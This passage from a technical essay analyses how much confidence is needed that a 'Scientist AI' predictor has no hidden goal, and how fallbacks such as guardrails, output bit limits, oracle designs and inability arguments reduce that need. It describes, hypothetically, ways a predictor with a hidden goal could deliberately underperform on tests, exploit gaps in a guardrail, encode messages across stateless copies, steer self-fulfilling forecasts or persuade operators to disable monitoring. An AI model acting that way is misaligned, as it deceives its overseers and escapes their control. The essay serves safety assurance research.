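where b and c are the confidence in each support, and p and q measure how well each would establish the claim by itself. If p and q are both 1, supports of 0.75 and 0.5 give 0.875. Complementary arguments get a weighted version of "and", which reduces to ordinary multiplication when both supports have full weight. With lower weights, some confidence remains even if one support is missing. This may be reasonable for a minor hazard, but not for one that could cause a catastrophe alone.

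A more recent method separates the two meanings of "alternative". Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, divide an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, and their usual setting for how fast uncertainty shrinks,

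belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

and the rest is uncertainty. They combine several sources of evidence about one claim by "fusion". For independent sources this amounts to adding up the observations. For safeguards of which any one is enough, they use "disjunction", where the combined belief is b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂. When every premise is necessary, they use "conjunction", a form of multiplication.

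The choice between fusion and disjunction changes the answer even when the observations are the same:

| Observations for each branch | Version 1: belief in goal-freeness (fusion) | Version 2: belief that at least one leg holds (disjunction) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for; 2 for | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 18 for; 18 against | 0.47 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the two branches have separate beliefs of 0.75 and 0.5. Treating two tests for goals as if either could make the deployment safe would raise the result from 0.80 to 0.875 without any new evidence. In the bottom row, the second branch has unfavorable evidence. In version 1, the inspection found signs of a goal, so belief in goal-freeness falls from 0.90 to 0.47. In version 2, the tests showed that the cap leaks. Belief stays at 0.90 because this is evidence against the cap, not against the predictor. The 2015 model can't represent either case because it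 sets disbelief to zero.

These calculations assume that the branches rest on separate evidence. Herd and colleagues warn that this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or the same AI model. For dependent evidence about a single claim, they recommend averaging, so that a second test that repeats the first one's mistakes doesn't count as new support. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work. A hidden goal that defeats both branches would be a severe case of dependence.

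There are also wider doubts about such numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, and got implausible results from all 12 by slightly changing the proposals' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments in which the premises of each step together strictly imply its conclusion, so that confidence in independent premises can be multiplied. They still find it useful to try out a range of values. The table is best read as that kind of exercise, comparing two structures rather than estimating any system's safety.

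### Inability, control and trustworthiness

The distinction between goal-freeness and fallbacks fits an older classification of safety arguments. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments about advanced AI into four categories and illustrated them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

| Category | Why the diamond is safe | What it would mean for a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant. | It lacks the skills to cause the harm, even without restrictions. |
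| Control | The robber is in jail. | Restrictions prevent it from causing the harm. |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal. | It would not cause the harm even if it could. |
| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond. | A credible AI adviser judges it to be safe. |

Clymer and colleagues list "non-agency" among the properties that could make an AI trustworthy, so the argument from goal-freeness is a trustworthiness argument. Inability and control are the natural fallbacks because neither depends on what the AI prefers. The first three categories also roughly match the three pillars: inability arguments correspond to limited intelligence, control arguments to limited affordances, and trustworthiness arguments to the absence of harmful goals.

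An argument in the right category can still fail the tests. The evidence for inability usually comes from the AI's own performance, and Clymer and colleagues warn that an advanced AI might deliberately underperform. Control arguments can depend on an unstated trustworthiness argument. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, a "watchdog" AI monitors another AI. The argument treats the monitored AI as hostile but assumes the watchdog is reliable, and that assumption needs a separate justification. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose using one Scientist AI as a guardrail for another. If both copies could have the same hidden goal, the guardrail is only as trustworthy as the predictor it checks. Deference has the same problem if the adviser is a copy of the predictor or came from the same training process.

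Clymer and colleagues also show how fallbacks can fit together, using a safety standard that the AI company Anthropic adopted in 2023. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

the AI cannot replicate by itself, or (its weights are secure and its actions are well monitored) → it is probably safe

The first leg is an inability argument and the second is a control argument. Neither relies on a claim about the AI's goals, so a developer could add goal-freeness as a third leg. The control leg requires two claims to both be true, and most fallbacks require more than two. For the chip described above, someone would have to show that it works as designed, that the predictor cannot alter it, that users cannot bypass it, and that the answers it lets through cannot cause the specified harm.

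## How far does a fallback lower the confidence needed in goal-freeness?

Even an unreliable fallback lets a developer accept more doubt about goal-freeness. How much more depends on how likely the fallback is to fail when the predictor has a harmful goal, and on how many chances it gets to fail.

### The basic relation

Take a harm that can happen only if the predictor has a harmful hidden goal and the fallbacks fail. Let d be the probability that the predictor has such a goal. Let f be the conditional failure probability, which is the probability that the fallbacks fail at some point in the deployment, given that the predictor has that goal. Then

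P(harm) ≤ d × f

The true probability may be lower, because a predictor could fail to cause the harm even with nothing in its way. If R is the risk budget for this harm, the deployment stays within it as long as

d ≤ R / f

The confidence needed that there is no harmful hidden goal is therefore 1 − R/f. For a budget of one in 100,000, this gives:

| Conditional failure probability f | Highest acceptable d | Confidence needed |
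|---|---|---|
| 1 (no working fallback) | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 99% |

Reducing f by a factor of ten allows ten times as much doubt about goal-freeness. A fallback that works only with honest predictors has f = 1, so the requirement in the top row still applies. If f were one in 100,000 or less, the fallback would meet the budget without any confidence in goal-freeness.

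The difference between 99.999% and 99.9% matters because evidence can support only limited confidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of a critical flaw between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. They add that British assessors commonly refuse to accept a probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence looks. A predictor is a large neural network, which is much harder to verify, so 99.999% confidence in its goal-freeness is unattainable by these standards. A fallback with f = 0.01 lowers the required confidence to 99.9%, which assessors might accept for simple software.

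The relation also shows how reliable the fallback must be for a given amount of doubt, since f can be at most R/d. In the earlier example, an assessor had 81% confidence in the premises of LawZero's argument. If the assessor treats the other 19% as the chance of a harmful goal, the fallback can fail in at most one of about 19,000 deployments where the AI has such a goal.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) describes a similar problem in aviation. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure of a system be expected during the whole life of an aircraft type. An assessor who is 90% sure that the software has no catastrophic faults could argue that it meets this requirement. But if the software did have faults, it might fail on 1% of flights, and Strigini and Povyakalo think few people would accept this without separate evidence that failures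 are rare even if faults exist. A fallback similarly protects against being wrong about goal-freeness.

### Harm that needs no hidden goal

A goal-free predictor can still contribute to harm through misuse or honest mistakes, both of which Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety argument. Let m be the probability of the specified harm from such causes, with the fallbacks in place. Then

P(harm) ≤ m + d × f

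and d may be at most (R − m)/f. If misuse and mistakes take up nine-tenths of the budget, only one in a million is left for hidden goals. With f = 0.01, the confidence needed rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, which cancels a tenfold improvement in the fallback. If m exceeds R, the deployment is over budget even if someone proves that the predictor is goal-free.

Some fallbacks, such as a filter that also stops human poisoners, reduce m as well as f. But a fallback can increase m by intervening when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight whose main instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitoring system had mistaken the aircraft's very fast rolling for faulty data and triggered a reset. A guardrail that withholds an accurate warning during an emergency could do similar damage. Bengio and colleagues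 therefore limit their framework to uses in which withholding an answer is the cautious choice.

### Doubt about the fallback itself

The value of f has to include the chance that the assessor is wrong about the fallback. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive a worst case for an expert who has confidence 1 − x that a failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so the overall failure probability is

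(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

An assessor might be 90% confident that f is at most 0.01. The value of f to use in R/f could then be as high as 0.109, and the confidence needed in goal-freeness would be about 99.99%, about the same as with a fallback that fails one time in ten. If the assessor is 99% confident in the bound on f, the value is at most about 0.02, and the confidence needed in goal-freeness falls to 99.95%.

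Bishop and colleagues wanted to examine an argument from the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Some people seem to have argued that reasonable confidence in this figure made it safe to treat a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands as certain. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim, which is more than "reasonable confidence" usually means.

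### The theorem about a possibly perfect channel

The bound d × f follows from the definition of conditional probability, but f is hard to measure because it is conditional on a hidden goal that nobody has observed. An ordinary failure rate from tests would be much easier to obtain. Littlewood and Rushby proved a theorem that shows when that rate is enough.

They consider a system with two channels, A and B, either of which can shut down a reactor. A demand is a situation in which the reactor has to shut down. Channel A is complex and fails on some demands. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. If both numbers are known, then

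P(the system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. So whenever the system fails, A has failed and B is imperfect.
2. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B.
3. Whether B is perfect has no influence on which demand arrives, so P(A fails | B is imperfect) = p_A.

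The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, illustrate step 3 with two urns. One holds a ball for each possible demand, and the other holds a ball for each program that B's developers might have written. The draws from the two urns are independent.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. Suppose 99% of demands are easy and neither channel ever fails on them, while on the hard 1% each channel independently fails one time in ten. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, and multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. The actual rate is one in 10,000, because both channels fail on one in 100 of the hard demands. The theorem avoids this problem because perfection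 does not vary from one demand to the next.

For a well-designed system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, so the product is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels and for links between the assessor's beliefs about the two.

### How well does goal-freeness fit the theorem?

Goal-freeness resembles perfection because training determines whether a predictor is goal-free before the first query, and a goal-free predictor never causes harm in pursuit of a hidden goal, however many queries it receives. The fallback corresponds to channel A. If the analogy were exact, a guardrail that misses one in 1,000 randomly chosen harmful outputs would have f = 0.001 for a single query, and 99% confidence in goal-freeness would be enough.

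The analogy fails at step 3. The demands on a reactor's protection system come from temperatures, pressures and flow rates, which a flaw in channel B does not change. The demands on a guardrail are the predictor's outputs. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful output in 1,000 because it overlooks an obscure class of chemicals. A predictor that makes random errors would rarely make one involving that class, but a predictor with a harmful goal that has learned of the gap could exploit it every time. P(A fails | B is imperfect) would then be close to 1, and the confidence needed would return to 99.999%.

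A predictor with a goal may also choose when to act on it. Suppose a guardrail is offline for one query in 1,000 at random, and the predictor can tell when. The theorem still holds for a single randomly chosen query, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. But Littlewood and Rushby explicitly leave aside the chance of surviving many demands. In a deployment with 10,000 queries, about ten would be unguarded, and the predictor might need only one of them. Tests may not reveal this strategy if the predictor recognises them as tests.

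The theorem also treats perfection as all or nothing, whereas agency comes in degrees. Zhao and colleagues extend it to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that could fail but probably never will in its lifetime. The extension adds a small term to the bound. Their example is a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years. For 99% confidence that it handles all 100, its failure probability per demand must be about one in 10,000. By the same standard, a predictor that answers a billion queries would need a failure probability of about one in 100 billion per query to count as quasi-goal-free. A weak preference that seldom affects an answer could therefore be negligible in a small trial but matter in a public release.

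### Exposure

Exposure is the number of occasions in a deployment on which a fallback could fail. If a fallback fails with probability q on each of N independent attempts to get past it, then

f = 1 − (1 − q)^N

A fallback that fails once in 10,000 attempts sounds reliable. But over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. With the same risk budget of one in 100,000, the confidence needed in goal-freeness goes up quickly:

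| Independent attempts | Conditional failure probability f | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 99.998% |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 99.999% |

After 10,000 attempts, the fallback adds almost nothing to the safety argument. A predictor with a harmful goal may try to get past the fallback far fewer times than it is queried. But a developer can't assume this without evidence about the predictor's strategy, so the cautious choice is to count every query as an attempt.

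More layers can help. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of N attacks gets past n defences, each of which fails with probability p, as 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N. Two layers with p = 0.01 let through one attack in 10,000 on average, so the chance that at least one of 10,000 attacks succeeds is 63%. A third such layer reduces this to 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a similar benefit from stacking safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. Both calculations assume that the layers fail independently, but a hidden goal could make them fail together.

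It also helps if someone notices the failed attempts. Suppose that each time the fallback blocks an attempt, there is a probability s that the operators recognise it and shut the predictor down for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that one gets through before the shutdown is

f = q / (q + s(1 − q))

With q = 0.0001 and s = 0.01, this is about 1%, so 99.9% confidence in goal-freeness is enough. This value of s requires the operators to recognise only one blocked attempt in 100. But a distorted probability may look just like an honest mistake, and then s could be close to zero.

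Without such detection, keeping f at 0.01 over 10,000 attempts requires q to be about one in a million. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 tests without a failure give 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. For one in a million, the same calculation requires about 4.6 million tests. More cautious methods can require more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) requires between 47,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands for a bound of one in 10,000, depending on the assumptions about the assessor's prior beliefs. It also warns against fixing a fault that a test reveals and restarting the count. It is more cautious to count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing.

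These numbers only apply if the test cases arise as often as they would in real use. Testers of a fallback would have to reproduce the attempts that a predictor with a harmful goal would choose. They also need to know whether their tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long run of successes can mean either that the system has no faults or that its results are so strongly correlated that the whole run is hardly more informative than one success. Further successes don't distinguish between the two. A predictor's good answers in tests leave the same kind of doubt about its goals.

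### A fallback that may be perfect

Repeated attempts increase the risk only if the fallback sometimes fails. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* gives an extreme example in which one defence always fails and another never does. Their average failure rate is 50%, but together they stop every attack.

It may therefore be better to aim for a fallback that might be perfect. Consider the chip that limits a predictor to 100 rounded answers a day. Suppose engineers are 99% sure, even assuming the predictor has a harmful goal, that the chip has no flaw the predictor could exploit and that the specified harm is impossible within the chip's limits. Then f is at most 0.01, however many attempts the predictor makes and whenever it makes them.

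Strigini and Povyakalo show that a claim that a system probably has no faults can be much easier to use over a long period than a claim about its failure rate. To be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 independent demands, an assessor could show either that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands or that there is a 90% chance it has no faults. The second claim also applies to any new use with the same range of demands, whereas a failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand occurs.

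This arrangement is closer to Littlewood and Rushby's original one, in which the channel that may be perfect is the simple one. Arguments from goal-freeness require near-certainty about the most complicated part of the system. A simple chip is a more natural candidate for perfection, provided its limits rule out the harm.

### How safety standards credit redundancy

Car makers have formal rules for reducing the requirements on one component when another protects against the same hazard. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard QM (ordinary quality management) or assigns it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. Development and checking must be more rigorous at each level, with D the strictest.

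*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* (Azevedo, Parker and colleagues) explains decomposition, the rule for sharing a level between components. The levels are numbered QM = 0, A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and D = 4. If a hazard can occur only when two independent and different components both fail, their numbers need only add up to the hazard's number. Two components at level B can therefore meet level D, as can one at A and one at C. A component that can cause the hazard alone must meet level D itself.

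For a predictor, the case for goal-freeness and the fallback could share the level D requirement if the harm requires both a hidden goal and a failed fallback. Safeguards against misuse that can cause the harm by itself would still have to meet the full level, just as m is deducted from the risk budget first. A component must also meet the requirements for every other hazard it can cause. If a hidden goal could lead the predictor to manipulate users despite the fallback, and manipulation were a level B hazard, the case for goal-freeness would have to meet at least level B.

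The levels measure the rigour of the work, although adding them resembles multiplying probabilities, where two factors of 0.01 make one of 0.0001. Azevedo and colleagues say that car makers use levels because methods for estimating the probability of software failure are immature. Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, stress that decomposition leaves the numerical targets for hardware failures unchanged. IEC 61508, the more general standard behind ISO 26262, does attach failure probabilities to its levels, but according to Bishop and colleagues it doesn't specify how confident anyone must be that a system meets them.

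Favaro and Piovesan give the example of a motor that must not start by mistake, a level D hazard. The danger exists only when the car exceeds a certain speed, so the engineers add a check that blocks the motor above that speed. The check alone doesn't lower any level. If it runs on the same processor as the main software, the two may share an operating system and memory, and the engineers would have to show that they are still independent. The engineers instead move the check to a small programmable circuit that has its own clock and power supply, contains no software, and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. The circuit can then carry level D while the main processor drops to QM, or the processor can take level C and the circuit level A.

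The aircraft guidance that Littlewood and Rushby cite has a similar option. A system that needs Level A, the strictest in aviation, can combine a main channel at the less strict Level C with a monitor at Level A. The monitor can be much simpler than the main channel. For a predictor, this would mean accepting weaker evidence of goal-freeness but requiring very strong evidence about the fallback.

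*Assurance of System Safety* (2019) distinguishes two ways to use redundancy. Engineers can keep the requirements on each part and get a safer system, or keep the system's overall requirement and relax those on the parts. A developer with a good fallback can likewise either reduce the risk or accept more doubt about goal-freeness. Engineers are also considering the second approach, called decomposition, for AI components in cars. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on systems that check, while running, whether their redundant parts are independent and diverse.

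For any reduction, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) requires that each part be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself and that the parts be sufficiently independent. If they aren't sufficiently independent, both keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Under this car makers' rule, LawZero's guardrail would not justify reducing the evidence required for goal-freeness, because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm and so isn't sufficiently independent of the predictor.

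## Can a limit on output serve as the fallback?

As the chip example showed, a limit on output is more promising against harms that require a lot of information than against harms that one wrong answer can cause. To know which case applies, a developer needs a rough estimate of the shortest sequence of answers that could cause harm, which is hard to make.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The idea of limiting an AI's output is older than the Scientist AI. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle's confinement works perfectly, so it can affect the world only through what people read. Even then, it might persuade, bribe or blackmail its readers into releasing it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an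 oracle gives little guarantee of safety.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's model is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises a reward. After each question, it picks one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ or e. The outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode with an ordinary reward. Any intelligent oracle picks e, because e eventually leads to its release, which earns the highest possible reward.

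A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list L of permitted answers, and its designers keep e off the list. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and permitting only messages shorter than K.

If L contains no harmful answer, a single question is safe whatever the oracle's goals are. For a series of questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke must also assume that the reward is episodic, meaning that the oracle pursues only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give several answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. But this is an assumption about the oracle's goals, and even if developers reward each answer separately, the oracle may have a hidden goal that concerns events years away.

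The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding each part before asking for the next, but this only restrains an oracle that seeks the reward.

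Without the episodic assumption, every possible sequence of answers over the whole deployment has to be harmless. A committee could review all 32 possible 5-bit messages, but not the roughly 10¹⁵ possible sequences of ten such messages.

### Counting the bits

An answer of B bits can take one of 2^B values, so a series of n answers carries at most nB bits. A thousand 8-bit probabilities carry up to 8,000 bits, as much as 1,000 characters of plain text. The chip described earlier rounds each answer to the nearest tenth, which leaves 11 possible values, or about 3.5 bits. At 100 answers a day, it could pass on the equivalent of about 43 characters daily, or 16,000 a year, which is several pages of text.

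*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the general rule that the capacity of an error-free channel is log₂ of the number of possible outputs, and that no later processing can add information. Engineers can therefore work out the limit from the output format alone, without trusting the AI.

The count has to include everything a reader can observe, as *Trident* (2026) illustrates. It describes a design for AI agents that read untrusted text, such as emails in which an attacker may have planted instructions. One language model reads the email but cannot act. Another plans the actions and learns about the email only through answers from fixed sets. Ordinary software deducts bits for each answer from a budget of β bits. Asking which of three vendors sent an invoice uses log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, whichever vendor the answer names. The length and order of a list also use bits if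 the format doesn't fix them. A notice that a step succeeded or failed can also reveal something about the email, so it uses one bit from a separate budget, σ.

With everything else held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of events. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, which doesn't assume that any of the language models behaves well. The attacker in *Trident* controls the email, not the model that reads it, but the same counting argument would apply if that model had a hidden goal.

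In the 2026 Scientist AI design, a released answer is either a B-bit fraction between 0 and 1 or a symbol for "no prediction". Bengio and colleagues leave B open. If B = 8, there are 255 fractions and one symbol, so each answer takes exactly 8 bits. But the system can also return the Explainer's statements with the number, and a 1,000-character explanation carries as much information as a thousand 8-bit probabilities. A developer who relies on a bit limit would have to count the explanations toward the limit or withhold them. Withholding them would sacrifice some of the inspection meant to expose hidden preferences.

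### When a few bits are enough

Some harms do need a lot of information. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses capping the data that leaves a data centre as a defence against the theft of model weights. If only 10 gigabytes get out, nobody can have stolen more than that by any method. The chip would need over 600,000 years to pass on that much. If the specified harm is the predictor copying itself out through its answers, the cap easily passes the goal test.

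The shortest harmful message is much harder to estimate when the receiver already knows a lot. Rinberg and colleagues had a small language model, Claude Haiku, attempt a problem and then ask ten yes/no questions about its solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answered them, and Haiku revised its work. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, the revisions corrected 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The ten answers carried at most ten bits of information, while a full response from Opus would have taken thousands.

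But most of that improvement didn't depend on Opus's answers. When Haiku answered its own questions, it still corrected 19% of the school mathematics problems it had missed, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On a programming benchmark the figures were 36% and 38%. So the experiment is weak evidence that ten bits can transfer much skill. A variant that Rinberg and colleagues only suggest is a more serious problem for a bit limit. If a weaker model writes N candidate solutions, a stronger one can identify the best in log₂ N bits. Someone whose own AI can draft 1,024 weapon designs, one of which works, needs only 10 bits from the predictor to find it, so K shrinks as other AI systems improve.

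Even a reliable value of K would not limit the harm an answer can do, because that depends on the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke's case for yes/no answers is that neither word is likely to get an oracle released, which is plausible if release takes persuasion. But suppose the operators of a chemical plant ask whether a valve is safe to open, and open it if the answer is "yes". One false "yes" causes an explosion, and the predictor has sent a single bit. If s stands for a sequence of answers, what matters is

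worst case = the largest value of P(harm | s) over all permitted sequences s

Shortening the list of permitted sequences helps only if it removes the dangerous ones. The plant's list has two entries, and the predictor is useless if it can't output "yes".

LawZero wants its predictor to serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, where its output amounts to "allow" or "block". One wrong "allow" could let a dangerous action through. A bit limit is least useful against such harms, because the answer takes only one bit. The argument from goal-freeness is also weakest here, since Bengio and colleagues' theorem covers only harms that require many errors or very large errors.

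*Trident* handles this by adding a policy on actions. In its running example, an agent handles a caterer's invoice, and the policy allows one payment of at most $5,000 to one of three vendors on file. A malicious email might steer the payment to the wrong vendor, but it can't supply a new account number. The bit budget limits how many courses of events the attacker can choose among, while the policy limits how bad any of them can be. In tests with four models, the system completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, and no tested attack succeeded when a human reviewed the doubtful actions. For a predictor, the equivalent would be a limit on what people and machines may do with its answers, which is a form of restricted deployment.

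### Predictors without memory

A limit on each answer is more useful if answers can't build on one another. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions an early proposal to reset an oracle after each question, so that it cannot manipulate its users over a long series of answers. The Scientist AI likewise has no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues call this statelessness a further mitigation, and their theorem doesn't depend on it.

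Statelessness does reduce the number of bits when the same query is repeated and the predictor also uses no randomness, because it must then give the same answer every time. Asking it one question a thousand times yields 8 bits instead of 8,000, but asking a thousand different questions can still yield 8,000.

Copies of a predictor can coordinate without memory or communication because they all have the same weights and so can use the same encoding scheme. Suppose a hidden goal involves sending a 30-character message, and the queries mention the date. The copy that answers on the first of the month can encode the first character in its probability, the copy that answers on the second can encode the second character, and so on.

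Without memory of earlier queries, a copy can't tell whether earlier answers had the intended effect unless the current query reveals it. Many queries will, because a user may paste in an earlier answer, or a newspaper article in the context may quote last week's forecast. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the context for the guardrail's harm estimates can include a history of past queries. This makes it easier to notice harm that builds up gradually, but it also restores some of the memory that statelessness removed from the predictor.

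### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also do harm through accurate forecasts. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 30% or higher. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so a predictor with the goal of making the bank fail can choose 90% without losing any accuracy.

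Accuracy is poor evidence that forecasts are harmless. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even though the forecasts influence those outcomes. He also shows that such forecasts can be undesirable, because they can explain none of the variation in the outcomes they bring about.

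*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example of this, in which a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it. Those patients now die sooner than before, which makes the model look even better at telling short survival from long. This model has no hidden goal, so in the earlier calculation its harm belongs to m, the risk from misuse and honest mistakes, but a predictor that caused the same harm on purpose would look just as good by this measure.

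Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. The question about the bank fails this condition. To apply the condition, people need to know how the world would react to each answer, and if they ask the predictor about this, they again depend on its honesty.

Bengio and colleagues allow such questions and treat the release of a forecast as an action with effects of its own. For each candidate number q, the system asks the predictor how likely y would be if it released q. It looks for a number that agrees with its own effects:

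q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here "do" means that the system sets the released answer to q, regardless of what the predictor would otherwise have output. In the bank example, 0.05 and 0.9 both satisfy the equation. If the auditable code outside the predictor is written to choose the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, it releases 0.05. For some questions no number satisfies the equation, because releasing any forecast would make that forecast inaccurate. The code can then release the number that comes closest to satisfying it.

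With an honest predictor, this moves the choice out of the network and into code that people can read. But if the predictor has a harmful goal, the code is choosing from options that the predictor supplied. The predictor could give the bank a 90% chance of failing whatever the system releases. Then 0.9 is the only number that satisfies the equation, so the code releases it, customers withdraw their money, and the bank probably fails. The guardrail wouldn't help either if the predictor gave the same 90% chance for the case with no forecast. Nobody would discover the false prediction about what a reassuring forecast would have done, because that forecast was never released. This protection therefore fails the goal test, and rounding the answers wouldn't fix it, since even a one-bit answer of "will fail" or "won't fail" could set off the withdrawals.

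### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of answers. It tries to remove the reason for steering. With some small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the true value F and scores the answer o. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before people read the answer:

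reward = −(F − o)² if the answer was erased, and 0 otherwise

The oracle does best by predicting the value F will have if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from influencing readers, because it receives a reward only when the answer goes unread.

They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. An unpublished prediction had no effect on a company. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 (4.2 + 3.6) after the oracle published a prediction of 6. Training reduced the error to zero for erased answers but not for published ones. Bengio and colleagues' equation would lead to a forecast of 10.5, which comes true once published (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual answer is less accurate but often more useful. Holtman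 (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want warnings that lead someone to prevent the harm.

Holtman also proposes a version without real erasures, in which the oracle plans as if its readers will see a blank screen. Both versions have a problem if people who see a blank screen ask a second oracle, because the first oracle's answer must then account for the effects of the second's. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) tries to remove the incentive to steer by making predictors compete in a zero-sum game, but it has shown this to work only in a toy environment.

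All these designs assume that the AI's goal is to maximize its score. A predictor with some other goal has no such reason to be honest. Suppose the system erases 1% of answers, and the predictor's goal is for a candidate to lose. If it reports 0.35 instead of 0.48, it loses a little score in one case out of 100 and influences voters in the other 99. The counterfactual oracle therefore gives no protection against a predictor with an arbitrary hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues say that a related proposal for disconnecting an AI from the effects of its answers inspired their work, but they rely mainly on training a predictor that never develops preferences.

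Erasures could still help operators check a predictor's claims. If banks with secret forecasts of a 90% chance of failure nearly always survived, the operators would learn that the published forecasts had been causing the failures. This check needs many similar cases, though, because with 1% of answers erased, a predictor that lied about a single bank would have a 99% chance of getting that forecast published.

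## Can inability to cause harm serve as the fallback?

An inability argument is the claim that a system couldn't cause the specified harm in a given setting even if it tried. This is difficult to support because most of the evidence comes from testing the system itself.

### The steps of the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. Their attacker is a human who uses an AI. When inability is a fallback for goal-freeness, the attacker is the predictor, and it has to work through the people who read its answers. The right-hand column adapts the template to this case:

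| Step | Cyberattack template | Predictor with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An amateur uses the AI to attack critical national infrastructure | The predictor persuades its operators to disable monitoring |
| Capabilities needed | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Understanding the operators, planning, arguing persuasively |
| Proxy tests | Hacking puzzles that resemble steps of an attack | Attempts to talk volunteers into a similar decision |
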